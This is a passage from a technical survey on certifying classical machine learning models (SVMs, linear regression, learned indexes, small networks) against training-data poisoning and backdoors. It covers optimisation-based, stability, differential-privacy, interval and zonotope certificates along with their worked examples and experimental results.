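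For larger C, Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, replace training with its optimality conditions. The weights are optimal exactly when every training point satisfies one of these conditions, where the margin is the point's label times its score:

- aᵢ = 0 and the margin is at least 1;
- aᵢ is between 0 and C and the margin is exactly 1;
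- aᵢ = C and the margin is at most 1.

The attacker's labels and the SVM's weights can now be variables in a single program, with yes-or-no variables selecting the condition that each point satisfies. The program still contains products of labels and weights, which are nonlinear. Because a label can only be −1 or +1, linear constraints can represent each product exactly. For a weight a and a label y, the constraints force the product z to equal a when y is +1 and −a when y is −1.

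The solver then minimises the test point's score, signed so that a positive value favours the original class. If the minimum is positive, no allowed attack changes the prediction. Otherwise, the solution contains labels that change it.

### Where the SVM certificate is exact

The certificate is exact for an SVM without an intercept, with any kernel. Sabanayagam and colleagues also tested it with a linear kernel. They apply it to neural networks using a theoretical result that an infinitely wide network trained with a regularised hinge loss behaves like an SVM with a particular kernel. For a finite-width network, the guarantee holds only with high probability and may no longer be exact.

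Solving the program can take exponential time. With m labelled training points, it has 3m yes-or-no variables and about m² products. Sabanayagam and colleagues therefore tested it on graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network and can learn from few labels. Most of their experiments used ten labelled nodes per class, so a two-class problem had 60 yes-or-no variables.

For a collective certificate, the attacker must choose one set of label flips to use against all test points. In the models compared on a two-class citation network, an attacker who could flip four of the 20 labels could change any single prediction, but every set of four flips left more than 40% of predictions unchanged. Even for ridge regression, a collective certificate is harder to compute than a certificate for a single test point, because the labels that matter most for one test point may matter little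 for another.

Changes to features are harder still, because they alter the kernel itself. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) gives a mixed-integer program for this case, but the resulting certificate is not exact.

### Poisoning a database index

A learned index uses a fitted line to predict each key's position in a sorted list, so a worse fit means a longer search. Inserting a key raises the position of every later key by one, so a single poisoned point changes many labels. *The Price of Tailoring the Index to Your Data* (Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2020) introduced this poisoning attack, and *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (Sato, Aumüller and Matsui) analyses its worst case.

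The attacker may insert unused whole numbers between the smallest and largest existing keys to maximise the mean squared error of the refitted line. This error includes the inserted keys, so the attacker's goal is the minimax loss, and counting the loss on poisoned points adds no slack here.

Sato and colleagues prove that the best single poisoned key is always next to an existing one. As the inserted key moves across a gap between two existing keys, its position in the order stays the same. The error may rise, fall, or fall and then rise, but it never peaks inside the gap. The attacker therefore needs to check only the two ends of each gap.

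A greedy attack, which inserts the best single key at each step, can miss the worst case. For the keys 2, 11, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39, it first inserts 12, which raises the error from 0.13 to 0.30, and then 10, which raises it to 0.56. The best pair is 37 and 38, which raises the error to 0.60. Kornaropoulos and colleagues had reported that the greedy attack matched an exhaustive search in every dataset they tested.

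When an attacker inserts several keys, every inserted key in an optimal attack is next to an existing key or connected to one by a run of other inserted keys. This makes an exact search possible for small cases, such as 50 keys and five insertions.

### An upper limit for larger indexes

For larger cases, Sato and colleagues compute an upper limit on the worst case in two steps. They first let the attacker insert any key more than once, including keys that already exist. They then make the learner choose the slope before the attack, but let it choose the intercept afterwards.

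For any positive slope, the worst attack puts all its keys either at one existing key or at the two ends of the range. The number of candidate attacks is therefore roughly proportional to the number of keys. For each candidate, the error is a quadratic function of the slope, so a simple numerical search finds the slope with the lowest worst-case error.

In 3,000 small cases where the exact answer was available, this upper limit was at most 9.2% above the exact answer, and the greedy attack reached at least 93.3% of the exact answer. In 6,000 larger trials, each with 1,000 original keys, the greedy attack reached at least 80% of the upper limit and 97% on average. In tests with other numbers of keys, the lowest result was 64% of the upper limit.

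Inserting 4% more keys raised the error by up to ten times, and inserting 20% made lookups up to 1.6 times slower. The poisoned keys lie close to real ones, so outlier filters are unlikely to catch them. A database operator can instead use the upper limit to calculate how many keys outsiders may add before the error could exceed an acceptable level. The guarantee covers one fitted line, but a full learned index combines many.

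## What guarantees come from regularisation and from noise added in training?

Exact certificates can take exponential time to compute when an attacker can change features as well as labels. A penalty on large weights gives a looser certificate that takes one division to compute. Adding random noise during training gives another kind of guarantee, which researchers first developed to protect privacy.

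### How far k replaced points can move the weights

Suppose the learner minimises the average loss plus a penalty,

J(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; zᵢ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²,

where zᵢ is the i-th training point and every loss is convex. Because J uses the average loss, λ = 0.01 with 10,000 points corresponds to a penalty of 100 in the earlier ridge formula. If no point's loss has a gradient longer than L, an attacker who replaces k of the n points moves the weights by at most 2kL/(nλ).

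The proof relies on strong convexity. The penalty makes J curve upwards at a rate of at least λ in every direction, so any two weight vectors a and b satisfy

⟨∇J(a) − ∇J(b), a − b⟩ ≥ λ‖a − b‖².

Let θ minimise J, and let θ′ minimise J′, the same objective on the poisoned data.

1. Since ∇J(θ) = 0, setting a = θ′ and b = θ gives ⟨∇J(θ′), θ′ − θ⟩ ≥ λ‖θ′ − θ‖².
2. Since ∇J′(θ′) = 0, ∇J(θ′) equals ∇J(θ′) − ∇J′(θ′). The penalty and the unchanged points cancel, which leaves 1/n times the difference between k original gradients and k replacement gradients. Its length is at most 2kL/n.
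3. An inner product is at most the product of the two lengths, so λ‖θ′ − θ‖² ≤ (2kL/n)‖θ′ − θ‖. Dividing by λ‖θ′ − θ‖ gives the bound.

With n = 10,000, λ = 0.01, L = 1 and k = 10, the weights move by at most 0.2. The score of a unit-length input therefore also changes by at most 0.2, and a score larger than 0.2 in absolute value cannot change sign. More generally, the prediction cannot change if k/n is below λ|score|/(2L). This limit on the poisoned share does not depend on the size of the dataset. At λ = 0.01 and L = 1, a score of 1 keeps its sign as long as fewer than 0.5% of the points are replaced.

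The bound is symmetric, so, like the label-flip certificates, it also works for a defender whose data may already be poisoned.

This argument comes from work on other problems. *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) bounds the change in a model when one training point is removed, and uses that bound to show that a stable learner's training error is close to its error on new data. *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate, 2009) bounds the change when one person's record is replaced, to find how much noise would hide that record. Its limit for unit-length features is 2/(nλ), which is the bound above with k = 1 and L = 1.

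A defender can often tighten the bound after training. The proof also works with the two datasets exchanged, so it can use the original points' gradients at the weights the defender already has. Many of these gradients are short because the model fits the points well. The defender can replace 2kL with kL plus the sum of the k longest of them. For label flips in logistic regression, the bound is tighter even without checking the gradients. A flip changes a point's gradient by exactly the length of its feature vector, so for unit-length features k flips move the weights by at most k/(nλ), half the general limit.

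### What a strong penalty costs

A larger λ shrinks the bound but also changes the model. Suppose 90% of the training points lie at (1, 0) with label +1 and 10% lie at (0.6, 0.8) with label −1. An SVM without an intercept gives these results.

| λ | Weights | Score at (1, 0) | Score at (0.6, 0.8) | Share of replacements that the prediction at (1, 0) survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | (1, −2) | 1 | −1 | just under 0.5% |
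| 1 | (0.84, −0.08) | 0.84 | 0.44 | just under 42% |

With the strong penalty, every point has the same influence on the weights, so no small group can move them far. But the minority class is also a small group, and the model misclassifies all of it. Bousquet and Elisseeff argue more generally that a stable learner must make more training errors than one that only minimises them.

### Large features and squared loss

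The gradient of the hinge loss is either zero or −yx, so L is the length of the longest feature vector the attacker may supply. Without a limit on that length, the attacker can do unlimited damage, as when a single point at x = 20 reversed an SVM's weight. Chaudhuri and colleagues assume that no feature vector is longer than 1. A defender can enforce this by shrinking each longer vector to length 1. Dividing the whole dataset by the length of its longest vector would be unsafe, because one poisoned vector of length 1,000 would shrink every clean point.

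The proof also fails if the model has an intercept that the penalty leaves out, since J may then be nearly flat in that direction. Bousquet and Elisseeff left this case open. A defender can avoid it by treating the intercept as the weight of a constant feature and penalising it too.

Squared loss needs more care because its gradient grows with the error. Half the squared loss has gradient (⟨θ, x⟩ − y)x, so no single L bounds the gradient for all weights. But the proof needs the bound only at the trained weights, and the penalty limits their length. Suppose labels lie between −1 and 1 and feature vectors have length at most 1. Zero weights give an average loss of at most 1/2, so the trained weights satisfy (λ/2)‖θ‖² ≤ 1/2. For λ = 0.01, their length is at most 10. Errors can then be as large as 11, so L is 11 and ten replaced points could move the weights by up to 2.2, compared with 0.2 for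 the hinge loss.

Bousquet and Elisseeff give a smaller constant for least squares, but it holds only if predictions stay within the range of the labels. A defender can lower L by capping the length of the weights. A cap of 2 lowers L to 3 and the limit for ten points to 0.6. A defender can also use the Huber loss, whose gradient stops growing for large errors. *Differentially Private Learning Beyond the Classical Dimensionality Regime* (2024) uses it for private linear regression.

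### Noise that hides one record

Differential privacy is a property of learners that use random noise. Let M(D) be the random model that a learner produces from dataset D. The learner is differentially private with parameter c if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible models,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^c × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

Researchers usually write ε for the privacy parameter c. With c = 0.1, changing one record raises the probability of any outcome by at most 10.5%, so the model reveals little about that record. A weaker version adds a small constant δ to the right-hand side.

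Linear models can get this property in two ways. The first, output perturbation, trains the model as usual, then adds a random vector b to its weights. Chaudhuri and colleagues draw b with a probability density proportional to exp(−β‖b‖), where β = nλc/2. Replacing one record moves the noise-free weights by at most 2/(nλ), so the density of the noisy weights at any point changes by a factor of at most exp(β × 2/(nλ)) = e^c.

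The noise can be large. For n = 10,000, λ = 0.01, c = 0.1 and 50 features, b has an average length of 10 and adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 to the score of a unit-length input, which is more than the SVM's usual margin of 1.

Objective perturbation instead adds the term ⟨b, θ⟩/n to the training objective before minimising it. By the same strong-convexity argument, this moves the weights by at most ‖b‖/(nλ), and often by less because the training losses add curvature. In the experiments of Chaudhuri and colleagues, objective perturbation generally gave more accurate models than output perturbation. The proof for objective perturbation requires a loss with a bounded second derivative, so they replaced the hinge loss with a smoothed version. *Revisiting Differentially Private Regression* (2015) showed that output perturbation does not need this smoothness, so it also works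 for an ordinary SVM.

Chaudhuri and colleagues also give a private way to choose λ. The method trains a model with each candidate value on a separate part of the data, then makes a randomised choice among the models. The privacy guarantee then covers the choice of λ too, whereas the stability bound assumes the defender fixed λ without using data the attacker could change.

### From privacy to a limit on poisoning

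Differential privacy limits how much changing one record can affect the distribution of trained models, and applying this limit k times covers an attacker who changes k records. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) uses this to bound the loss an attacker can cause on average over the training noise.

Let C be any loss that is never negative. Its average equals the area under the curve P(C > a) as a runs from zero to infinity. For each a, the models with C > a form a set, so one changed record multiplies that probability by at most e^c. The whole area therefore grows by at most the same factor, and after k changes

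expected loss after poisoning ≤ e^(kc) × expected loss before.

For c = 0.1 and k = 16, the factor is e^1.6 ≈ 4.95, so an expected error of 2% stays below 10%. The limit rises quickly as k grows, and at 40 or more changes it exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. More data helps indirectly, because the same amount of noise then gives a smaller c.

The version with δ also requires the loss to have an upper limit. If the loss is at most 1, the bound gains an extra term δ(e^(kc) − 1)/(e^c − 1). With δ = 10⁻⁵ and the same c and k, this term adds only 0.04 percentage points.

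### Attacks on private regression

Ma and colleagues tested how much of this permitted damage an attacker can cause. Their attack first picks k training points, either those with the largest gradients or those that move furthest in a trial attack on the whole dataset. It then adjusts these points by gradient descent, averaging over the learner's noise. The attacker knows the data and the algorithm but not the particular noise the learner will draw.

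Ma and colleagues attacked logistic regression with objective perturbation and c = 0.1 on a synthetic dataset of 317 points. Changing ten points gave an average loss of 0.60 on the attacker's evaluation set, and changing all 317 gave 1.79. For 317 changes, the privacy guarantee allows the loss to grow by a factor of about 6 × 10¹³. They suggest that their bound is loose because it ignores how the victim learns, and that stronger attacks may also exist. The first explanation clearly matters here, because without the noise, the penalty alone would keep the norm of the weight vector below 6.7, so the average loss could never exceed about 6.7.

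They also tested the attack on two real datasets, with both output and objective perturbation. In records of 310 orthopaedic patients, the attacker wanted logistic regression to classify ten similar abnormal cases as normal. The attack reduced the average loss on these false labels below 0.69, the loss of a model that gives every patient a score of zero. In data on 1,598 red wines, the attacker wanted private ridge regression to give a very poor wine a high rating. Changing 100 wines brought the prediction much closer to that target. With c = 1, the guarantee for 100 changes is only that the attacker cannot reduce the expected squared distance from the target below e⁻¹⁰⁰ (about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴) times its original value.

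### From an average to a single prediction

The 10% limit in the earlier example is an average over the training noise, but a defender normally deploys one model, and an unlucky draw of noise could make that model much worse than the average. An average error below 10% guarantees only that the probability of an error above 50% is less than 20%.

With a different loss, the average gives a certificate for a single test point. Let the loss C be 1 if the trained model puts the test point in a particular class, and 0 otherwise. The average of C is that class's share of the vote among models trained with different noise. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) uses this step for models that many users train together. If there are two classes and the losing class has 1% of the vote, k changes raise its share to at most e^(kc) × 1%. For c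 = 0.1, this stays below half up to k = 39, so 39 changes cannot change the majority prediction.

Adding noise to the training procedure instead of the labels is another form of randomized smoothing. Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing borrows from differential privacy.

For output perturbation of a two-class linear model, the majority vote gives no stronger guarantee than the stability bound. The noise is as likely to raise a score as to lower it, so the majority always agrees with the noise-free model. The privacy argument can never certify that prediction against more replacements than the stability bound does, and often certifies it against far fewer. In the example with 50 features, the stability bound certifies a prediction with a noise-free score of 0.5 against 24 replacements, while the privacy argument certifies it against only about three.

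### Noisy gradient descent and backdoors

Training noise is more useful for models that lack a stability bound, such as neural networks. DP-SGD, the standard private training method, uses a random batch of points at each step, clips each point's gradient to a maximum length and adds Gaussian noise to the sum. A poisoned point can affect a step only if it is in the batch, and clipping limits the size of that effect.

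*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) derives tighter pointwise certificates for this method. A single pair of c and δ only partly describes the privacy that the noise provides, so the paper computes a privacy profile, which gives the smallest valid δ for every c. It computes a separate profile for each way of dividing the attacker's changes between added and removed points, and certifies a prediction only if the outcome of the vote stays the same in every case.

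A Gaussian approximation from the paper shows roughly how the certificate depends on the length of training. If each point enters a batch with probability 1/100 and the noise has a standard deviation equal to the clipping length, changing one point shifts the outcome of each step by about 0.01 standard deviations. The total shift grows with the square root of the number of steps, reaching about 0.1 standard deviations after 100 steps. With two classes, a class that wins 99% of the vote has a margin of 2.33 standard deviations, which is enough to withstand 23 changed points after 100 steps but only eight after 800.

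The paper's experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 gave higher certified accuracy than an earlier analysis of DP-SGD by Liu and colleagues (2023). The paper also reports a flaw in that analysis, which did not account for several poisoned points in one batch shifting the gradient further than one can. To cover backdoors, the paper also adds noise to the test input and combines the two privacy profiles into one certificate.

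Rose and Oprea build their certificates from the same family of divergences that defines privacy profiles. Their certificates cover only attackers who replace points, while the DP-SGD certificate covers additions and removals. Both methods estimate the vote by training many models, whereas the stability bound requires training only one, provided the model is linear, the loss is convex and the penalty is fixed.

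## How can poisoning be bounded through the steps of gradient descent?

The stability bound and the sorting method apply only if training reaches the minimum of the loss. Gradient descent moves the weights towards the minimum step by step and often stops before reaching it. One way to certify a model trained this way is to work out, after each step, which weights an attacker could have produced.

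### Carrying an interval through each update

Sosnin and colleagues call their version of this idea Abstract Gradient Training. It replaces each weight with a parameter interval, whose lower and upper limits hold under every allowed attack. At the start, both limits equal the initial weight. Suppose the attacker may tamper with k points in a batch, changing each one's features by at most Δ and its label by at most ν. For a linear model, each update takes four steps.

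1. For every point in the batch, find the lowest and highest score that any weights in the current intervals could give it.
2. Use these scores to find the lowest and highest gradient for each weight, once for the point as given and once allowing for tampering.
3. For each weight, add up the highest gradients of the points as given, then add the k largest increases that tampering could cause. Do the same for the lowest gradients.
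4. Divide both totals by the batch size to get limits on the average gradient. The new lower limit on the weight is the old lower limit minus the step size times the highest average gradient. The new upper limit is the old upper limit minus the step size times the lowest.

After the last update, the defender uses the final intervals to bound a test point's score, as in the interval method of Meyer and colleagues.

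The result is sound, but each step can make the bound looser. Step 3, like the method of Meyer and colleagues, chooses the k worst points separately for each weight, even if no single attack could use them all.

Interval arithmetic can also lose information within a single gradient, because it treats each occurrence of a variable as independent. Suppose a point has x = 1 and label y = 1, the loss is (θx − y)²/2 with θ = 0.5, and the attacker can move x anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1. The gradient with respect to θ is (0.5x − 1)x, which stays between −0.5 and −0.495. Interval arithmetic first bounds the error 0.5x − 1 between −0.55 and −0.45, then multiplies it by the full range of x. The resulting range, from −0.605 to −0.405, is forty times as wide as the true one.

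### Two steps with four points

The subtraction in step 4 is the largest source of slack. Suppose all four training points are at (1, 1), each has loss (θx − y)²/2, the step size is 0.5 and θ starts at 0. The attacker may move one label by up to 0.5. Without poisoning, θ reaches 0.5 after one step and 0.75 after two.

At θ = 0, each clean point has a gradient of −1. The attacker can change one of the four gradients by up to 0.5, which changes the average by up to 0.125. The average gradient therefore lies between −1.125 and −0.875, and the first step puts θ in the interval [0.4375, 0.5625]. This is exactly the range the attacker can reach.

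In the second step, the clean gradients θ − 1 lie between −0.5625 and −0.4375. Poison can again move the average by 0.125, which puts it between −0.6875 and −0.3125. The new limits are

- lower: 0.4375 + 0.5 × 0.3125 ≈ 0.594;
- upper: 0.5625 + 0.5 × 0.6875 ≈ 0.906.

The attacker cannot reach either limit. After two steps, θ equals 0.75 times the average label, which the attacker can move only between 0.875 and 1.125. θ therefore stays within [0.656, 0.844].

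The upper limit combines the highest weight, 0.5625, with a clean gradient of −0.5625, which occurs only at the lowest weight, 0.4375. In a real run, a higher weight gets a smaller upward update, so each step halves any existing difference between the weights. The interval calculation treats the weight and its gradient as unrelated, so each step multiplies the existing width by 1.5. New poison then adds 0.125 to the width in both cases.

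| Steps | Clean weight | Width of the reachable range | Width of the computed interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.188 | 0.313 |
| 5 | 0.969 | 0.242 | 1.65 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.250 | 14.2 |

As training continues, the reachable range approaches the exact least-squares answer, [0.875, 1.125], but the computed interval widens until it is useless. Smaller steps don't help. With a step size of 0.05, the clean weight takes 27 steps to reach 0.75, and by then the interval is 0.68 wide, more than twice its width after two large steps.

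The gradient of the hinge loss is either −yx or zero, so an interval's existing width causes further widening only through points whose loss could be either zero or positive for weights in that interval. Once the interval is wide enough that there are many such points, it grows quickly here too.

### Unlimited points need clipping

The calculation so far needs a limit on how far each tampered point can move. Without one, a single replaced point can have a gradient of any size, so it can move the weight to any value in one step.

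Clipping every gradient to a maximum size κ, as DP-SGD does, limits how much a poisoned point can change the average gradient. To find the highest average gradient for a weight, the defender keeps the b − k largest of the b clean gradients, adds k gradients equal to κ, and divides the sum by b. In the four-point example with κ = 1, the three remaining clean gradients are −1 and the replacement is between −1 and 1, so the average is between −1 and −0.5. After one step, the weight is between 0.25 and 0.5. With κ = 2, the range widens to between 0.125 and 0.625.

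Clipping changes how the model is trained as well as the proof. A clean point that the model fits badly also has a large gradient, so a low clipping threshold κ limits what the model can learn from it.

### The budget applies to each batch

In Abstract Gradient Training, k is the number of tampered points in a batch, not in the whole dataset. Suppose 10,000 points are split into 100 batches of 100. A certificate for k = 5 covers any attack on five points, and even an attack on 500 points if it puts five in every batch. It doesn't cover an attack on six points in the same batch. To cover an attack on any 100 points, the defender must set k = 100, which means allowing for an attacker who controls an entire batch.

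Larger batches give better certificates. Five bad points are 5% of a batch of 100, but only 0.05% of 10,000. Larger batches also mean fewer updates per pass through the data, so the intervals have fewer chances to grow. The method's developers acknowledge that useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes than usual.

In their MNIST experiment, the researchers took this to an extreme by putting all 60,000 training images in one batch and making three passes, so they updated the model only three times. They reduced each image to 32 features and allowed the attacker to flip labels. They compared their certified accuracy with published results for the label smoothing of Rosenfeld and colleagues and for partition voting. Abstract Gradient Training did better than smoothing only when the attacker could flip few labels, and never did better than voting. Part of its advantage over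 smoothing may come from a model that was more accurate to begin with, since the smoothed classifier was inaccurate even without an attack.

The interval method needs much less computation than voting, which used 3,000 models for this task. Each MNIST update took 1.6 seconds with intervals and 1.1 seconds without. The method also covers feature changes and backdoors, and works for neural networks. In one test, the developers fine-tuned the final layers of a retinal-scan classifier on batches of 6,000 scans, half of them from a disease class that an attacker might have mislabelled. The certified accuracy stayed above the model's accuracy before fine-tuning as long as fewer than about 600 labels per batch could be wrong.

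### Symbols that keep track of shared errors

One way to stop the intervals from growing is to track the source of each uncertainty. *Learning from Uncertain Data* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses zonotopes to do this for ridge regression. A zonotope describes a set of possible values as a fixed centre plus multiples of symbols, each of which can take any value from −1 to 1. A symbol that appears in two quantities has the same value in both.

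In the four-point example, suppose the defender knows which label may be wrong and writes it as 1 + 0.5e. The average label is then 1 + 0.125e, and the weight after one step is 0.5 + 0.0625e. The second step gives

(0.5 + 0.0625e) − 0.5 × [(0.5 + 0.0625e) − (1 + 0.125e)] = 0.75 + 0.09375e.

As e runs from −1 to 1, the weight runs from 0.656 to 0.844, which is the exact reachable range. The e in the weight partly cancels the e in the gradient.

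If any of the four labels could be wrong, each needs its own symbol, and the weight becomes 0.75 + 0.09375(e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄). An ordinary zonotope allows all four symbols to reach 1 together, which means four bad labels. To allow only k bad labels, the defender can sum only the k largest coefficients. This extends the sorting method of Meyer and colleagues to models that stop training early. With squared loss and fixed features, the weights after any fixed number of steps are a constant plus a weighted sum of the labels, so sorting gives the exact worst case for a prediction without interval arithmetic.

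Uncertain features are harder to handle because they multiply the weights. If a feature is 1 + 0.1e and a weight is 0.5 + 0.05e, their product is 0.5 + 0.1e + 0.005e². Further steps produce higher powers and products of different symbols, and the number of terms grows exponentially. Zhu and colleagues replace each non-linear term with a new symbol that covers its range. Here e² lies between 0 and 1, so 0.005e² becomes 0.0025 + 0.0025f, where f is a new symbol. They also merge small terms to keep the expression short. Both changes enlarge the set of weights, and simple versions of the method can still diverge.

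To avoid this, Zhu and colleagues split the weights into three parts and solve for them in order:

- the ordinary ridge solution at the centre of the uncertain data;
- a part that is linear in the data's symbols, found by solving linear equations;
- a box that covers all the remaining non-linear terms, whose side lengths solve another set of linear equations.

Poisoning can be bounded by finding a set of weights that, as a whole, another step of gradient descent would leave unchanged. This set provably contains the best ridge weights for every possible version of the data. The defender can compute it directly, without running the individual steps.

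### How much the symbols help

Zhu and colleagues tested their system on data about the fuel consumption of 392 cars and the medical charges of 1,338 people. They counted a prediction as robust if its possible values spanned less than 5% of the label range for the cars and 0.8% for the medical charges. When only labels were uncertain, their zonotope method certified more predictions than the interval method of Meyer and colleagues in every setting. In some settings with large label errors, it certified every prediction, while the interval method failed to certify most of them. Zhu and colleagues did not compare their method with Meyer and colleagues' exact calculation, which would have been a harder test.

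The advantage over earlier work is therefore clearest for features. When Zhu and colleagues made the cars' recorded weights uncertain, the system could still certify predictions, though fewer than with label errors of a similar size. They also compared its limits on test loss with the true range, which they found by enumerating every possible dataset. The limits were close to the true range for small errors, but the gap widened as the errors grew and the non-linear terms mattered more.

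In these experiments, the researchers fixed in advance which points were uncertain. This suits missing values and known measurement errors. If an attacker could tamper with any k points, the defender would have to treat every point as uncertain. That would lose the limit of k points, and for feature changes there is no simple way to restore it by sorting.

### Solving each step exactly

*MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) keeps parameter intervals but computes their new limits exactly at every step. For each weight, a solver finds the lowest and highest values the update could produce, given the current intervals and the allowed changes to the data. A model with m weights therefore requires solving 2m optimisation problems per step. These problems contain products of variables, such as weights times features, and binary variables for losses that switch between two formulas,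 such as the hinge loss.

The solver handles the old weight and its gradient in the same problem, so it cannot combine a high weight with the gradient of a low one. In the second step of the four-point example, the new weight is 0.5θ plus half the average label. With θ between 0.4375 and 0.5625, the solver finds the exact interval for the new weight, [0.656, 0.844]. Intervals can now shrink as well as grow, and Lorenz and colleagues argue that this keeps convex training stable.

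The bounds are still somewhat loose because the method passes only a box of weights from one step to the next. Suppose the four training points have two features, both equal to 1, and both weights start at 0. The two weights receive the same updates, so they stay equal and a test point at (1, −1) always has a score of 0. But if each weight could be anywhere from 0.4375 to 0.5625, the box also contains unequal weights, so the bounds on the score are −0.125 and 0.125.

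This calculation also lets the attacker choose different data at each step. Suppose a model trains on a single point with label 1, whose feature may lie anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1, with a step size of 0.5 from θ = 0. In the first step, the largest feature raises the weight most. In the second, the best choice is about 0.91, because the weight is now high enough that a larger feature would raise it less. Using a different feature at each step gives an upper limit of 0.777 on the weight after two steps. An attacker who must choose one value before training can reach only 0.767.

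Lorenz and colleagues compared the method with Abstract Gradient Training and with FullCert, their earlier interval method. They used Two-Moons, a synthetic dataset with two interlocking half-circles, and let the attacker slightly change the features of every training point. The table shows certified accuracy.

| Largest feature change | Abstract Gradient Training | FullCert | MIBP-Cert |
|---|---|---|---|
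| 0.0001 | 83.8% | 83.9% | 83.3% |
| 0.001 | 82.3% | 82.2% | 82.0% |
| 0.01 | 69.0% | 71.5% | 81.4% |

The exact steps help only when the changes are large enough for the interval methods to lose accuracy. At the largest change, FullCert's results had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points across random seeds, compared with less than 0.1 for MIBP-Cert. On small neural networks trained to recognise two types of iris flower, MIBP-Cert certified 100% of the test points for changes of 0.1 and 40% for changes of 0.3, while FullCert certified 88% and 20%.

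A solver can also handle more detailed descriptions of possible data errors. Lorenz and colleagues used survey answers from 714 older adults, some of whom had skipped questions about their mental health. They let each missing answer take any valid value, and 98.6% of the test predictions stayed the same whatever the values were. When they allowed for respondents rating their mental health one level too high, 91.5% stayed the same. The model was right for only 56.3% of the test cases to begin with, so many of these stable predictions were wrong.

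The amount of computation depends heavily on the batch size and the size of the changes. Solvers divide such problems into branches and rule out those that cannot contain the answer. In the first two training steps, the solver explored four branches with batches of 10 and changes of 0.01, but 174,552 with batches of 100 and changes of 0.1. Large batches therefore require a lot of computation here, although they make the interval method more accurate.

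### The whole training run as one program

The exact program of Sosnin and colleagues removes the remaining slack by covering the whole training run at once. Its main parts are these.

- Each training point has a yes-or-no variable that is 1 if the attacker tampers with it, and these variables may add up to at most k.
- Each point also has variables for its features and label. They must equal the original values unless the first variable is 1.
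- Each training step has its own copy of the weights, linked to the previous copy by the gradient update. For the hinge loss, another yes-or-no variable records whether a point's loss is positive at that step.
- Each test point has a yes-or-no variable for its predicted class, and the solver maximises the number of errors.

A tampered point keeps the same features and label every time training uses it. In the single-point example, the program would find the true limit of 0.767. The budget k now also applies to the whole dataset rather than to each batch.

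As it runs, the solver finds more damaging attacks and lowers its upper limit on the damage. When the best attack's damage equals the limit, the solver has found the worst attack and an exact certificate. If time runs out first, the upper limit is still a valid certificate.

The program needs a range for each quantity so that its yes-or-no variables can switch constraints on and off, and tighter ranges make it easier to solve. Sosnin and colleagues calculate initial ranges with interval arithmetic, then tighten them by solving smaller problems. They solve two of these problems for one artificial test point, which can lie anywhere in a region containing all the real ones, instead of two for every real test point. For attacks that replace points, they also calculate the gradients of clean points and replacements separately, because otherwise every clean point would need ranges wide enough for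 any possible replacement.

### Results on three small datasets

All the experiments used a single linear layer and a limit of one hour per problem.

| Dataset | Training points | Features | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 80 | 4 | replace 8 points |
| Diabetes (disease progression) | 320 | 10 | move 50 labels by up to 0.5 each |
| Halfmoons (two half-circles) | 100 | 9, computed from 2 | flip labels |

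Even the Iris problem is large for a solver. Training passes over the 80 points four times in batches of 20, which makes 16 updates and requires 320 yes-or-no variables for the hinge losses alone. Tighter ranges brought the upper limit down faster but hardly helped the solver find better attacks. Sosnin and colleagues therefore added a separate search that swaps a few tampered points at a time and retrains the model to measure the damage. The combination greatly reduced the time needed to prove that an attack was the worst possible.

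On the Diabetes dataset, the attacker tried to keep the average training loss as high as possible throughout training. The best attack made the loss swing up and down instead of settling. Sorting the labels would not solve the attacker's optimisation problem, because the squared losses depend on products of label changes.

On Halfmoons, the solver could prove that it had found the worst attack only for budgets of fewer than six label flips. With 100 labels, there are about 3.9 million ways to flip four and 75 million ways to flip five. Sosnin and colleagues note that checking every combination is feasible for up to about four flips, so the program goes only slightly beyond brute force for label flips. It adds more for feature changes and replacements, which brute force cannot check exhaustively because they can take infinitely many values.

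In the same experiments, the existing step-by-step methods, including MIBP-Cert, certified an accuracy of 0%. Sosnin and colleagues attribute this to the small datasets, in which each tampered point has a large influence. The result is consistent with MIBP-Cert's 100% on two types of iris, because the attacker there could move features only slightly, while here it could replace a tenth of the training set. When there were too many flips for the solver to handle exactly, its upper limit was still informative, and this limit is never worse than the interval method's.

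The time needed to solve the exact program can grow exponentially, as it can for the NP-complete problem that Gupta and colleagues study. For now, the program is mainly useful for showing how loose the faster methods are on small problems.

### One training run at a time

Abstract Gradient Training, MIBP-Cert and the exact program all fix the initial weights, the order of the data, the step sizes and the number of steps. Each certificate therefore applies to one random seed. In the four-point example, starting from θ = 2 gives a reachable range of [1.156, 1.344] after two steps, which does not overlap with the range from θ = 0.

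The certificate also assumes that a tampered point keeps the original point's place in the batches. If an attacker deletes a point and the training software moves every later point forward by one place, most batches change and the certificate no longer applies. The defender can make the interval method independent of the order by taking the largest and smallest gradients from the whole dataset instead of from each batch, but this widens the intervals.

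An attacker can also influence the number of steps indirectly. Developers often stop training when the error on a validation set stops falling. If that error depends on the poisoned training data, so does the stopping time, and a certificate for 100 steps does not cover a run that the attacker causes to stop after 60.

The zonotope method and the stability bound avoid these conditions because they describe the minimum of the training loss, which doesn't depend on the steps taken to reach it. However, they require training to reach that minimum. With a ridge penalty, a defender can allow for training that stops slightly short, because weights at which the gradient has length g are at most g/λ from the minimum. If training always continues until the gradient is shorter than g, adding 2g/λ to the stability bound covers both the clean and the poisoned run. With λ = 0.01 and g = 0.0001, this raises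 the earlier bound for ten replaced points from 0.2 to 0.22.

### When no amount of poison reaches the target

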